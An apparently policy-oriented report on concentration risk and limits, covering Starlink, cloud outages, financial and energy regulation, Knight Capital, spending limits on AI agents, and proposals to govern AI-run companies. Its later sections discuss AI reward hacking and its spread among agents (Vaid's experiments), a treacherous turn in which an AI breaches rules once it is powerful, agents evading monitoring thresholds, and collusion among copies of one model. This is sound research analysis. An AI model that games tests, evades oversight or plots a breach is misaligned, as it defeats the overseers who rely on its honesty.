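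The report is about a different incident from the better-known one in Crimea. Musk says that Crimea never had coverage and that he refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, had written that Musk switched the coverage off, but later conceded that this account was flawed.

If Reuters' sources are right, Musk, a private citizen, changed the course of a battle. He may not have broken any rule. SpaceX had donated some of the equipment, and its president said in 2023 that the company never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for attacks. Musk may also have had a good reason, but Ukraine's problem was how much depended on one owner's judgment.

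Ukraine was also in no position to punish SpaceX, because it had no comparable service to switch to. Its officials tried to win Musk over after the outage. The United States had more leverage, with about $22bn in SpaceX contracts, but it relied on the company's spacecraft to carry astronauts. When Musk and President Trump fell out in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft before backing down. Future contracts are part of SpaceX's continuation value, but the threat to cancel them is weak if the customer can't manage without the supplier.

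By mid-2025 SpaceX operated more than 7,900 satellites, about two thirds of all those active. OneWeb, its most advanced rival in low orbit, had about 650. Poland pays for several satellite systems despite the cost. "In wartime, you want redundancy," its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told reporters. A second system also helps in accidents, such as the software fault that took Starlink down worldwide for several hours in July 2025, including along the Ukrainian front.

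### Cloud concentration and the AWS outage

Cloud companies rent out computers and software over the internet. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon received 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Britain's competition authority found that year that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year.

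On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) began to fail in Northern Virginia, its most popular region. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, based on the times given in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that a hidden defect triggered it, in the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database. Other programs could no longer find the database, so AWS services that relied on it also failed. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). In Britain the outage affected Lloyds Bank and the tax authority.

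AWS divides each region into separate groups of data centres so that customers can survive the loss of one. But every group in Northern Virginia used the same DynamoDB address, so spreading an application across several groups did not help.

Cloud companies can also cut off a customer on purpose. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

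An N-1 rule for the whole cloud industry would require the other providers to have enough spare capacity to replace the largest. If the largest has market share s, the others together need spare capacity equal to s/(1 − s) of their normal load.

| Share of the largest provider | Spare capacity the others need |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 29% (Amazon) | 41% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 67% | 200% |

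A cap on market share would therefore make backup cheaper. With a 10% cap, the other providers would need about a quarter as much spare capacity to replace any one company as they would need to replace Amazon. Customers would also need software and up-to-date data that worked on another company's system.

### What the EU and UK rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses financial firms' dependence on technology companies. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must test their systems, report serious incidents and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. Before signing a contract with such a supplier, they must consider whether they could easily replace it and whether they already depend on it too much.

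Firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts and make it available to regulators. Regulators can therefore work out how much the financial system depends on one company, whereas nobody could add up Archegos's debts to its banks. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

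Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a company refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it refuses, for up to six months, which adds up to less than two days' revenue. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the company's services.

The British regime also began in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then map what its services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report major incidents. Regulators can give it orders and, if it breaks the rules, restrict its business with financial firms. The Treasury had not designated any company when AWS failed that October.

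Neither regime caps a supplier's market share. DORA's preamble rejects "rigid caps" because they might hinder business and restrict firms' freedom to choose their contracts. Both regimes mainly add supervision, which might have found the defect at AWS but would not have reduced the number of firms that relied on AWS.

Without a cap, regulators also find it hard to use their strongest penalties. If a third of banks ran on one cloud, ordering them all to leave could cause the disruption the regulator wanted to prevent. Governments have the same difficulty when they threaten to close a very large bank.

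### Keeping power stations and grids under separate owners

EU energy law limits common ownership of power stations and the high-voltage grid, because a company that owns both can delay its rivals' connections or avoid building lines that would bring in cheaper power. Regulators may find this hard to prove, since the company can give a technical excuse.

*Ownership unbundling* has been the standard arrangement since a 2009 directive. No one who controls a company that generates or sells electricity may also control the transmission grid or vote its shares, and vice versa. The same person may not sit on both boards. Similar rules cover gas. These rules are more like a separation of powers than a share cap, because a generator can grow as large as competition law allows but can't also decide whether its rivals' power reaches customers.

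The rules had a large effect in Lithuania, where Russia's Gazprom was the only gas supplier and owned 37% of the pipeline company. Lithuania chose full unbundling, and Gazprom sold its stake in 2014. After the sale, a supplier that cut off Lithuania's gas would no longer have a say over pipelines that could bring in gas from elsewhere.

Other countries used an exception for energy companies that already owned their grids in September 2009. Governments could let these companies keep the grid in a subsidiary with independent management and close supervision, as France did with the electricity company EDF. This avoids a forced sale, but the owner still has a financial reason to favour its own power stations, so the exception depends on regulators noticing when that happens.

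Britain has gone further by separating the organization that balances the grid from the company that owns the wires. National Grid did both jobs in England and Wales until October 2024, when the balancing business became the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO).

### The cost of having more operators

Splitting a network gives up economies of scale. A company that owns both a power station and its grid connection can plan them together, whereas separate owners have to negotiate. Suppose a cloud provider needs a $100m security team whatever its size. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $10bn but 10% for one earning $1bn, so smaller companies might settle for weaker protection.

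There are also more companies to protect. Suppose one large provider has a 2% chance of complete failure each year, while ten smaller ones, with a tenth of the customers each, each have an independent 5% chance.

| | One large provider | Ten smaller providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 2% | 40% |
| Average share of customers affected in a year | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that more than half of providers fail in a year | 2% | 0.0003% |

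With ten providers, the average customer is worse off, but a national breakdown is far less likely. On these figures, splitting the provider reduces expected harm only if losing the whole service is more than 25 times as harmful as losing a tenth of it. That may be true of payments or military communications, but probably not of video streaming.

Britain's small generators show how hard it can be to supervise many owners. Most didn't need a licence, and the grid operator could not see their output in real time. More than 200MW switched off when the frequency reached 49 hertz, although a 2010 rule had lowered the permitted setting for generators above 5MW to 47 hertz. Ofgem thought some owners might never have changed their settings. Many small companies can fail together if they use the same equipment or software, as the approvers at Bybit did when they all trusted one false display.

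Regulators could limit these costs by applying N-1 only to services that must keep running. A bank might keep a second provider ready to process card payments and leave everything else with the first. If card payments used 5% of the bank's computing, the backup would add about 5% to its computing bill, plus the cost of maintaining software for two systems. The bank would have to test the backup with the first provider switched off, because both might depend on the same service without anyone noticing.

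## Spending and trading limits on automated agents

Software that trades or spends money needs automatic limits because people could not react in time. Britain's grid cuts off customers automatically in an emergency for the same reason, rather than waiting for engineers to act. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460m in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its trading software.

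### What went wrong at Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still had a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code activated the old program.

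The old program split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count, without checking that the program still worked, so the server now kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5bn of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15bn of other shares that it would have to buy back.

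From about 8am, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they did not usually read emails of that type. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up, and could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers tried to fix the fault while the software went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too.

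### Alerts and hard limits

Knight had set a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. At that morning's average speed, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. Knight lost about 7% of its $6.65bn position, and a 7% loss on $2m would have been about $140,000.

The limit had no effect because Knight had never connected it to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

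An *alert* reports that trading or spending has passed a limit, while a *hard limit* blocks anything beyond it. Even a perfect alert would have been too slow for Knight, because the software would have added about another $148m to the position if someone had taken one minute to respond. Ronin had built its withdrawal limit into its software, so the limit held in 2024 even though the signature check had failed.

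A hard limit also has to count pending orders, which Knight's limits for its trading groups didn't do. Suppose a trader with a $2m limit holds $1.5m of shares and sends ten buy orders of $400,000 each at once. Any one of them alone would leave him under the limit, so software that counts only completed trades lets all ten through, and he ends up with $5.5m of shares.

### The Market Access Rule

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), known as the Market Access Rule, requires any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls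 comply with the rule.

Under the rule, each broker sets its own threshold. This avoids having to find one number for every firm, the problem that makes limits on speculative positions so contentious, but it relies on each broker to consider what could go wrong. Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the software that sent orders malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5m when one of its systems traded using test data, and the firm fixed only that system.

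According to the SEC, Knight had been violating the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the accident. The SEC could have acted on this earlier violation, but it brought no case until after Knight had lost the money.

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12m, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). That was less than 3% of what the accident had cost. A larger fine would hardly have given Knight a stronger reason to prevent the accident, since it already stood to lose far more. But a larger fine might have made other brokers check their controls, which matters because such accidents also affect other investors. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%.

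### How people limit what AI agents spend

Knight's software could only trade shares, but newer AI agents can shop almost anywhere. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working when the user is away, and in November it gave them a way to pay.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which began with American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, lets an agent propose a purchase but not complete it alone. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network waits for this approval before issuing a *payment token*, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also promises a security check for every purchase and says that agents never get the user's card details.

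OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely to agents, after setting "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods", according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa also expected people to approve most purchases only at first. For businesses, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agent actions that change data need human approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change that setting.

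There is a good reason to relax these checks. Shlomit Wagman, who founded an AI company, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just a faster checkout button. Someone who gets a hundred requests a day may also approve them without reading them.

Other systems limit how much the agent can spend instead of asking the user about each payment. With PayBox, a wallet from the cryptocurrency company MoonPay, the user deposits money in advance and the agent spends from that balance (Fortune, 2026). Unless the wallet refills automatically, the agent can't spend more than the balance.

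The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, uses tokens that are each limited to a specific amount and merchant, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Powered by Agentic Commerce Protocol*. A thief who stole a $40 token for one shop could spend at most $40 there. Visa's system for OpenAI ties card credentials to a particular agent and authorizes payments in real time (The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*).

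Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user asked for and approved. If an agent changed a $100 limit in a mandate to $1,000, the signature would no longer match. But a mandate works as a hard limit only if the payment company checks each payment against it and refuses those that don't fit. Otherwise it is evidence for a later dispute.

Wagman also points out that a purchase can be within the spending limit and still be wrong. An agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday might book nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorized the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered, so it is unclear who should bear the loss. She proposes that mandates also record instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", and that the industry decide in advance who pays when an agent ignores them.

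### Many small payments

A limit on each payment does little to limit losses if an agent can make thousands of payments. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent make payments of up to $50 without approval, and a dishonest seller tricks the agent into paying $49 every minute. The company loses $70,560 a day, although every payment is within the limit.

The company could add a limit of $500 a day, which would stop the agent after ten payments. But many agents can start *subagents*, which are copies or helpers that do part of the work. If the agent starts 20 of them and each has its own $500 limit, together they can spend $9,800 a day.

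| Limits in addition to $50 per payment | Most the seller can get in a day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (one agent) | $70,560 | $2.1m |
| $500 a day for each of 20 subagents | $9,800 | $294,000 |
| $500 a day for all subagents combined | $490 | $14,700 |
| $500 a day and $2,000 a month for all combined | $490 | $1,960 |

The combined limit has to hold even when several subagents pay at the same time. If $50 is left and all 20 subagents check the balance at once, each sees enough for a $49 payment, and together they spend $980. To prevent this, the system should deduct the money when a payment starts, just as Knight needed to count orders that were still waiting.

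When an owner uses several wallets, no single wallet shows total spending. A limit on the bank account that funds them all would cap that total, provided the agents could not borrow.

These limits will matter more as agents buy things that people rarely check. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing services on their own, within limits their users set. Such purchases may be small and frequent, so a user might not notice a problem until the monthly bill arrives.

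### Limits that depend on an agent's test results

The limits described so far apply whether or not an agent is reliable. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that agents earn larger budgets by passing tests. In the lowest of five tiers, an agent may carry out small, pre-approved tasks. Higher tiers allow it to negotiate its own contracts, then to start subagents, and finally to modify itself.

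Baxi uses three tests. One measures whether the agent still follows instructions when they are shortened, another whether it rejects invented facts, and the third whether it adjusts its position in an ethical dilemma as new conflicts and pressures arise. The lowest result determines the agent's tier, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another.

Suppose the five tiers require scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on every test. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.55 belongs in tier 2. The scores also lose value with age. If they shrink by about 10% a month, the 0.55 counts as only 0.41 after three months, and the agent drops to tier 1 until it passes again. Agents are also retested at random, and any change to an agent's software cancels its certificate.

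Delegation cannot raise an agent's permissions. A tier-4 agent may delegate a tier-3 task only to an agent that has reached tier 3, and the tier-4 agent remains liable for the other's violations. In a longer chain, the lowest tier held by any agent limits them all.

Baxi offers proofs of three results. The first is that an agent's exposure never exceeds its tier's budget. This follows almost directly from the rules, since the system is supposed to refuse any contract that would exceed the budget. The paper leaves the means of enforcement to later work, though it suggests deposits or escrow. Knight also had a limit, and its problem was that nothing enforced it.

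The guarantee also limits only *exposure*, meaning the total penalties in an agent's contracts, not the harm it could do. An agent managing a database under a contract with a $100 penalty might delete records worth $1m. The ceiling applies to each agent separately, so an owner with a hundred agents, each with a $1,000 ceiling, could have $100,000 at risk. The delegation rule prevents these agents from reaching a higher tier together, but it does not add up their budgets.

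The second result is that agents earn more by becoming more robust than by becoming more capable. Baxi assumes that every tier has work, that higher tiers pay more per task, and that no more agents qualify for a higher tier than for a lower one. The profit formula also divides each tier's work equally among qualifying agents and leaves out the cost of improving them. Greater capability therefore can't raise an agent's income in this model, though in a real market a more capable agent would probably win more work. Baxi acknowledges that the incentive weakens if most of the work is in the lowest tier.

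The proof of the third result, that the whole economy never becomes less safe as it grows, does not work. Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of all agents, weighted by exposure. Suppose the only agent has a robustness of 0.9 and $10,000 of exposure, so safety is 0.9. If a second agent joins with a robustness of 0.5 and $1,000 of exposure, the average falls to 0.86, even if both agents are in the correct tier. The proof shows that the new agent adds a positive amount to the total, but the average can still fall.

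Nobody has yet tested the whole system, even in a simulation. Baxi ran the individual tests on seven to nine models, and four of the seven that took the ethical test passed. The system also covers only tasks whose results a computer can check. That excludes strategic advice and open-ended research, which are among the more valuable work an agent might do.

### What a spending limit does not cover

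An agent can do a great deal of harm without spending anything, and a limit on payments does not prevent this. The agent could still send a customer list to a competitor or write persuasive messages to thousands of voters.

Companies control access separately. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. Users decide what it may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Some businesses also keep agents out altogether. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, and United Airlines announced restrictions in November 2026.

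John Voorhees tried a dot for several days and writes in *OpenAI's Dots* (2026) that it began with access only to its own computer and asked permission for each new tool. The requests felt natural to him and made him comfortable letting it do more. Approving tools one at a time has the same weakness as approving payments one at a time, because each request can look harmless while the total grows. Permission to read email, for example, may also let an agent reset the passwords to the user's other accounts.

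## Proposed caps on the size and powers of AI-run organizations

A limit on what one agent can spend does not stop a company made up of agents from growing very large. Legal scholars and AI researchers have therefore proposed rules for whole organizations of AIs. Some cap what an organization can control, and others make the organization easier to punish. None has a track record yet, so the case for each depends mostly on argument.

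### Companies run by AIs and owned by people

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company called an *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. AIs would run it, and identified people would own it.

The proposal starts from the problem of working out which AI to punish. An AI agent can copy itself, share a task with agents from other developers and vanish seconds later. In the paper's opening example, a householder in 2030 lets an AI speed up their internet connection, and a swarm of agents ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

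The government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key, and an action would count as the company's only if it was signed with that key. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions. A public register would list the owners and what each agent may commit the company to, such as contracts of up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. If an agent tried to sign a $15,000 contract, the other party's software would check the register and reject it.

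This works only if both sides use the register. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that skipped the check might share liability for any harm.

The entries in the register are size caps that each company chooses for itself. They protect the company from its agents and show outsiders whom they are dealing with, but they do not limit the company as a whole. The proposal relies on property and liability for that. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, so a court that can confiscate them can influence what the AI does. The paper predicts that the AIs in charge will share broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals, and that companies that choose badly will lose their assets and fail.

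*From Slaves to Synths* (2026) is sceptical of new legal persons, because limited liability already encourages companies to take risks at other people's expense. Like Shavell's underfunded utility, an A-corp with $1m in assets would have little reason to avoid a $1bn accident. The register helps a little, since a court could also pursue the named owners if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

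### An AI that behaves well until it is strong

AI safety researchers worry about a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI follows the rules while it is weak and breaks them once nobody can stop it. An A-corp might make this easier by giving the AI a legal way to build up resources.

Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate resources held inside an A-corp. They add that an AI that can prosper lawfully has less to gain by going rogue. Other A-corps would profit from trade and order, so they would have a reason to resist one that went rogue. The tools that AIs develop to monitor their own subagents could also help people monitor A-corps.

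A company is easier to deter from a breach when it has visible assets that can be collected as a penalty, lawful prospects it would lose, and monitors and watchful rivals who make punishment more likely. But the gain from a breach also rises as the company grows, and a very large company may be hard to punish.

Suppose an A-corp that is caught loses its assets and future profits of equal value, and that its most profitable breach would bring in half the value of its assets. That breach is worth committing, in expected profit, whenever the chance of punishment is below 25%, whatever the company's size. Suppose also that this chance falls as the company grows, because more customers depend on it and it can afford more lawyers and lobbyists.

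| Assets | Gain from the breach | Loss if punished | Chance of punishment | Expected loss | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $5m | $20m | 90% | $18m | No |
| $1bn | $500m | $2bn | 60% | $1.2bn | No |
| $100bn | $50bn | $200bn | 20% | $40bn | Yes |

The AI in charge might keep the rules for years and then break them when the organization's assets reached $100bn, without any change in its goals. Better lawful prospects would only move the threshold. If future profits were worth three times the assets, a breach would be profitable once the chance of punishment fell below 12.5%.

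*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies pose no special shutdown problem, because a government can dissolve the companies it creates. This is convincing for a $10m company, but if a government had the legal power to dissolve a $100bn company, the disruption might be too severe for it to do so, as with the largest banks.

Arbel and colleagues mention that voters might choose to limit an A-corp's size directly, through a licensing system that ties how large it may grow to its record of trustworthiness. They list this among several options, including banning AI from critical sectors, and do not develop it.

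A licence like this would screen out careless and impatient AIs, but not a patient one, whose record at $10m and $1bn would look the same as an honest AI's. A fixed ceiling of a few billion dollars would stop the patient AI before a breach became profitable, but would also hold back honest companies. A record may also go out of date. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the A-corp, objects that the proposal treats AI agents as persistent and stable. If an A-corp replaces the model that runs it, ten years of good behaviour by the old model may be weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

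Another difficulty is that the AI decides whether to commit a breach, but the wealth at stake belongs to the human owners. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends, though they think an owner might let a productive AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Suppose the AI running the $1bn company controls 5% of the company's wealth. It would then lose $100m if caught, not $2bn, and its expected loss would be $60m. A breach that let it keep the whole $500m would be profitable for the AI, even though the threat of losing $2bn would deter the owner.

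Badly run A-corps tend to fail, but that doesn't help much either. Failure can remove companies that commit many small breaches and are penalized for them, but a company that gets away with one decisive breach keeps its assets.

### Quotas, deposits and taxes in markets of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose limits that are closer to caps. They argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a group of more limited agents. For example, to write a financial report, one agent could find company filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyze them, while a fourth coordinated the work. Testing each agent separately would not show what the group can do.

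One proposal would have agents trade with one another in markets that connect to the internet and the banking system only through monitored channels. Each market would contain separate sub-markets. An agent that runs code, for example, could contact one that retrieves data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This separation resembles the rule that keeps power stations and grids under separate owners.

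Resource quotas would apply only after a warning sign. The paper's examples are a group that monopolizes computing power, an agent that creates new agents very quickly, and a sudden jump in test scores. The market's software could then isolate the agents and ration their resources. In an emergency, it could switch off the tools that let agents modify themselves.

Such a quota places no burden on ordinary companies, which is an advantage over the position limits that Pirrong criticized. But much like the silver exchange's emergency limits on the Hunts, it takes effect only after a group has become powerful.

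Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing their transactions. They propose changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. That makes it harder to approach the limit in small steps, but an honest company can't be sure of obeying a limit it doesn't know. Secret thresholds therefore seem better suited to triggering an inspection or a short pause than to imposing a fine.

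Agents that take on high-stakes work would also have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. If the overseer catches half of all breaches and the agent has nothing else to lose, deterring a $1m theft would take a deposit of more than $2m. Ethereum does something similar with staked coins, but there two conflicting signatures prove the offence. Negligence is a matter of judgment, and an AI overseer might miss the same things as the agent.

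The paper also lists taxes on accumulating excessive computing power. These could discourage a company from hoarding chips for ordinary profit, but not from hoarding them for a decisive breach. If an extra $10bn of computing power made a $100bn theft possible, a 50% tax would add only $5bn to the cost.

Tomašev and colleagues give no figures for the quotas, deposits or taxes, and say many of their measures still need to be developed. They also point out that a market like this needs some central control. Whoever captured the central system, whether people or a group of AIs, could disable the safeguards or use them against others.

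### Separate branches for agents

AI agents often plan a task, carry it out and judge the result themselves. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes dividing this work among three branches. The legislative branch would set a task's goals and limits, the executive branch would do the work within them, and the judicial branch would check the result before anything irreversible happened. The plan also includes forfeitable deposits and a progressive tax on monopolies. Both would use a digital token linked to the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, so the foundation has an interest in the plan's success.

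*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a companion paper, divides the roles among agents, software and people. Agents would propose rules, vote on them and publish them as code on a blockchain. Ordinary software would carry out the work under those rules. People would be the judges, and each agent's human owner would receive its rewards and penalties. People would also write the basic rules, which agents could not change. These would include minimum deposits and the thresholds at which software freezes suspicious work.

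The main advantage is that people can read the code even if they can't follow the agents' reasoning. The blockchain would show how the agents' programs connect to one another, but not what happens inside each program.

Separating powers works only if the branches don't collude, as the budget example showed. In *AgentCity*, the people responsible for punishing agents include owners who profit from them. An owner whose agents cheat successfully has a reason not to punish them. The design assumes that most owners are reasonable. If every agent had one vote, a person who owned 600 of 1,000 agents could also write all the rules that agents are allowed to write.

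Four official "clerk" agents would register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang restrict what the clerks may do and make their actions auditable, but leave the problem of untrustworthy clerks to future work. A clerk that wrote different code from what the agents had agreed could make law on its own until an auditor noticed.

### Limits on how independently an AI acts

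Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose capping the agency of the AI itself. They measure agency by how rigidly an AI sticks to its preferences, how well it works without human guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, so a very capable system could still have little agency.

To measure persistence, for example, researchers would train a simple detector, called a *probe*, to recognize it in the numbers inside a model as it runs. They would use a second probe to find which way to shift those numbers, then keep shifting them until the first probe gave the desired reading. Other researchers have used this method to adjust a model's internal estimate of its user's age and education, but Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that it works for agency.

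Regulators could test agents before release, set lower caps for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and ban anyone from exceeding an overall ceiling. The paper gives no figure for the ceiling.

An organization can be far more persistent than any of its agents. If a company's agents each work for ten minutes, write notes and hand over to a new agent, each might score low on persistence, but the company could follow one plan for years. A probe inside a single model would not detect the company's persistence.

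The proposals differ in what someone would have to measure and who would enforce the limit.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A-corps | Owners, assets and each agent's authority | Courts, the register and businesses that check credentials |
| Quotas in agent markets | Computing power, new agents and jumps in test scores | Market software, independent overseers and regulators |
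| Separate branches | Votes, transactions and quality of work | Blockchain software and human owners |
| Limits on agency | Rigidity, independence and persistence inside a model | Regulators |

Enforcement also depends on where the agents meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A company can control all the agents it runs itself. On a platform that several companies share, it has to rely on common rules. On the open internet there is no central authority, so no single company can enforce a quota.

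### Many companies run by one model

Futures and banking regulators count firms together if they have the same owner. This may be the wrong test for AI-run companies. A thousand A-corps with unrelated owners could all use copies of the same model because it was the best one available.

Whether copies of an AI would act together depends on their goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine a copy of Claude that wants users to get help, no matter which copy provides it. This copy would expect exact copies to share its goal and could safely give them control of its company. If it instead wanted to be the one that helps, other copies would be rivals. Different instructions could also divide them, for example if one copy has to book a traveller's flight to Istanbul and another wants that traveller to go to Copenhagen.

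If the copies did cooperate, a cap on each company would do little. A breach that a court could easily punish at one company might overwhelm the courts if a thousand companies committed it on the same day.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would split into many small companies to escape liability. Each new company would have to pay for registration and raise its own capital, and splitting would make operating harder. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This argument is reasonable when one owner is trying to evade a rule, but it doesn't apply when a thousand unrelated customers have each already paid for their own company.

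Regulators could count these companies together only if they knew which model runs each one. The A-corp proposal deliberately leaves out this information so that the law can work without anyone having to know how many AIs a company contains or what kind they are. Adding the model's name to the register would be a small change, and it would let regulators cap the share of an industry that any one model runs, say at 20% of payment companies.

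That would force some companies to use a worse or more expensive model. It would also leave unclear what counts as a different model, since two versions from one developer may behave almost identically, and even competitors' models make many of the same mistakes. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require developers to train models in more varied ways, which would address the cause more directly.

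### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents may also break rules together without sharing an owner or a plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass a particular test, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

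When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which software marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some teams started cheating without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

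Punishing the first cheat only partly deterred other agents. When a note said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. They may have seen the rejected code as a useful method, since it passed a test that honest code could not.

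To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings.

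Warnings worked much better if they came early. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In a smaller experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% compared with 32%). But when a fresh agent took over using only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so handing work to new agents may remove much of the influence.

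These results undermine the assumption that agents break rules independently. Suppose a payment needs approval from five agents, each of which would wrongly approve it 4% of the time. If they err independently, all five would approve it about once in ten million times. If they have all seen the system accept a similar payment, and each now approves at the 94% rate from the coding experiment, all five would approve it 73% of the time. Payments may well differ from code, but the agents could all wrongly approve the same payment even if nobody bribed them or stole their keys.

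In the experiments, each agent cheated on its own copy of a task and could succeed without the others, so the results do not show agents planning a breach together. To seize a company or a network, agents would have to divide the work, choose when to act and trust one another. The agents in the experiments also had no money or future business to lose, so the results provide little evidence of how much a real penalty would deter them.

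The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident outside the laboratory in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

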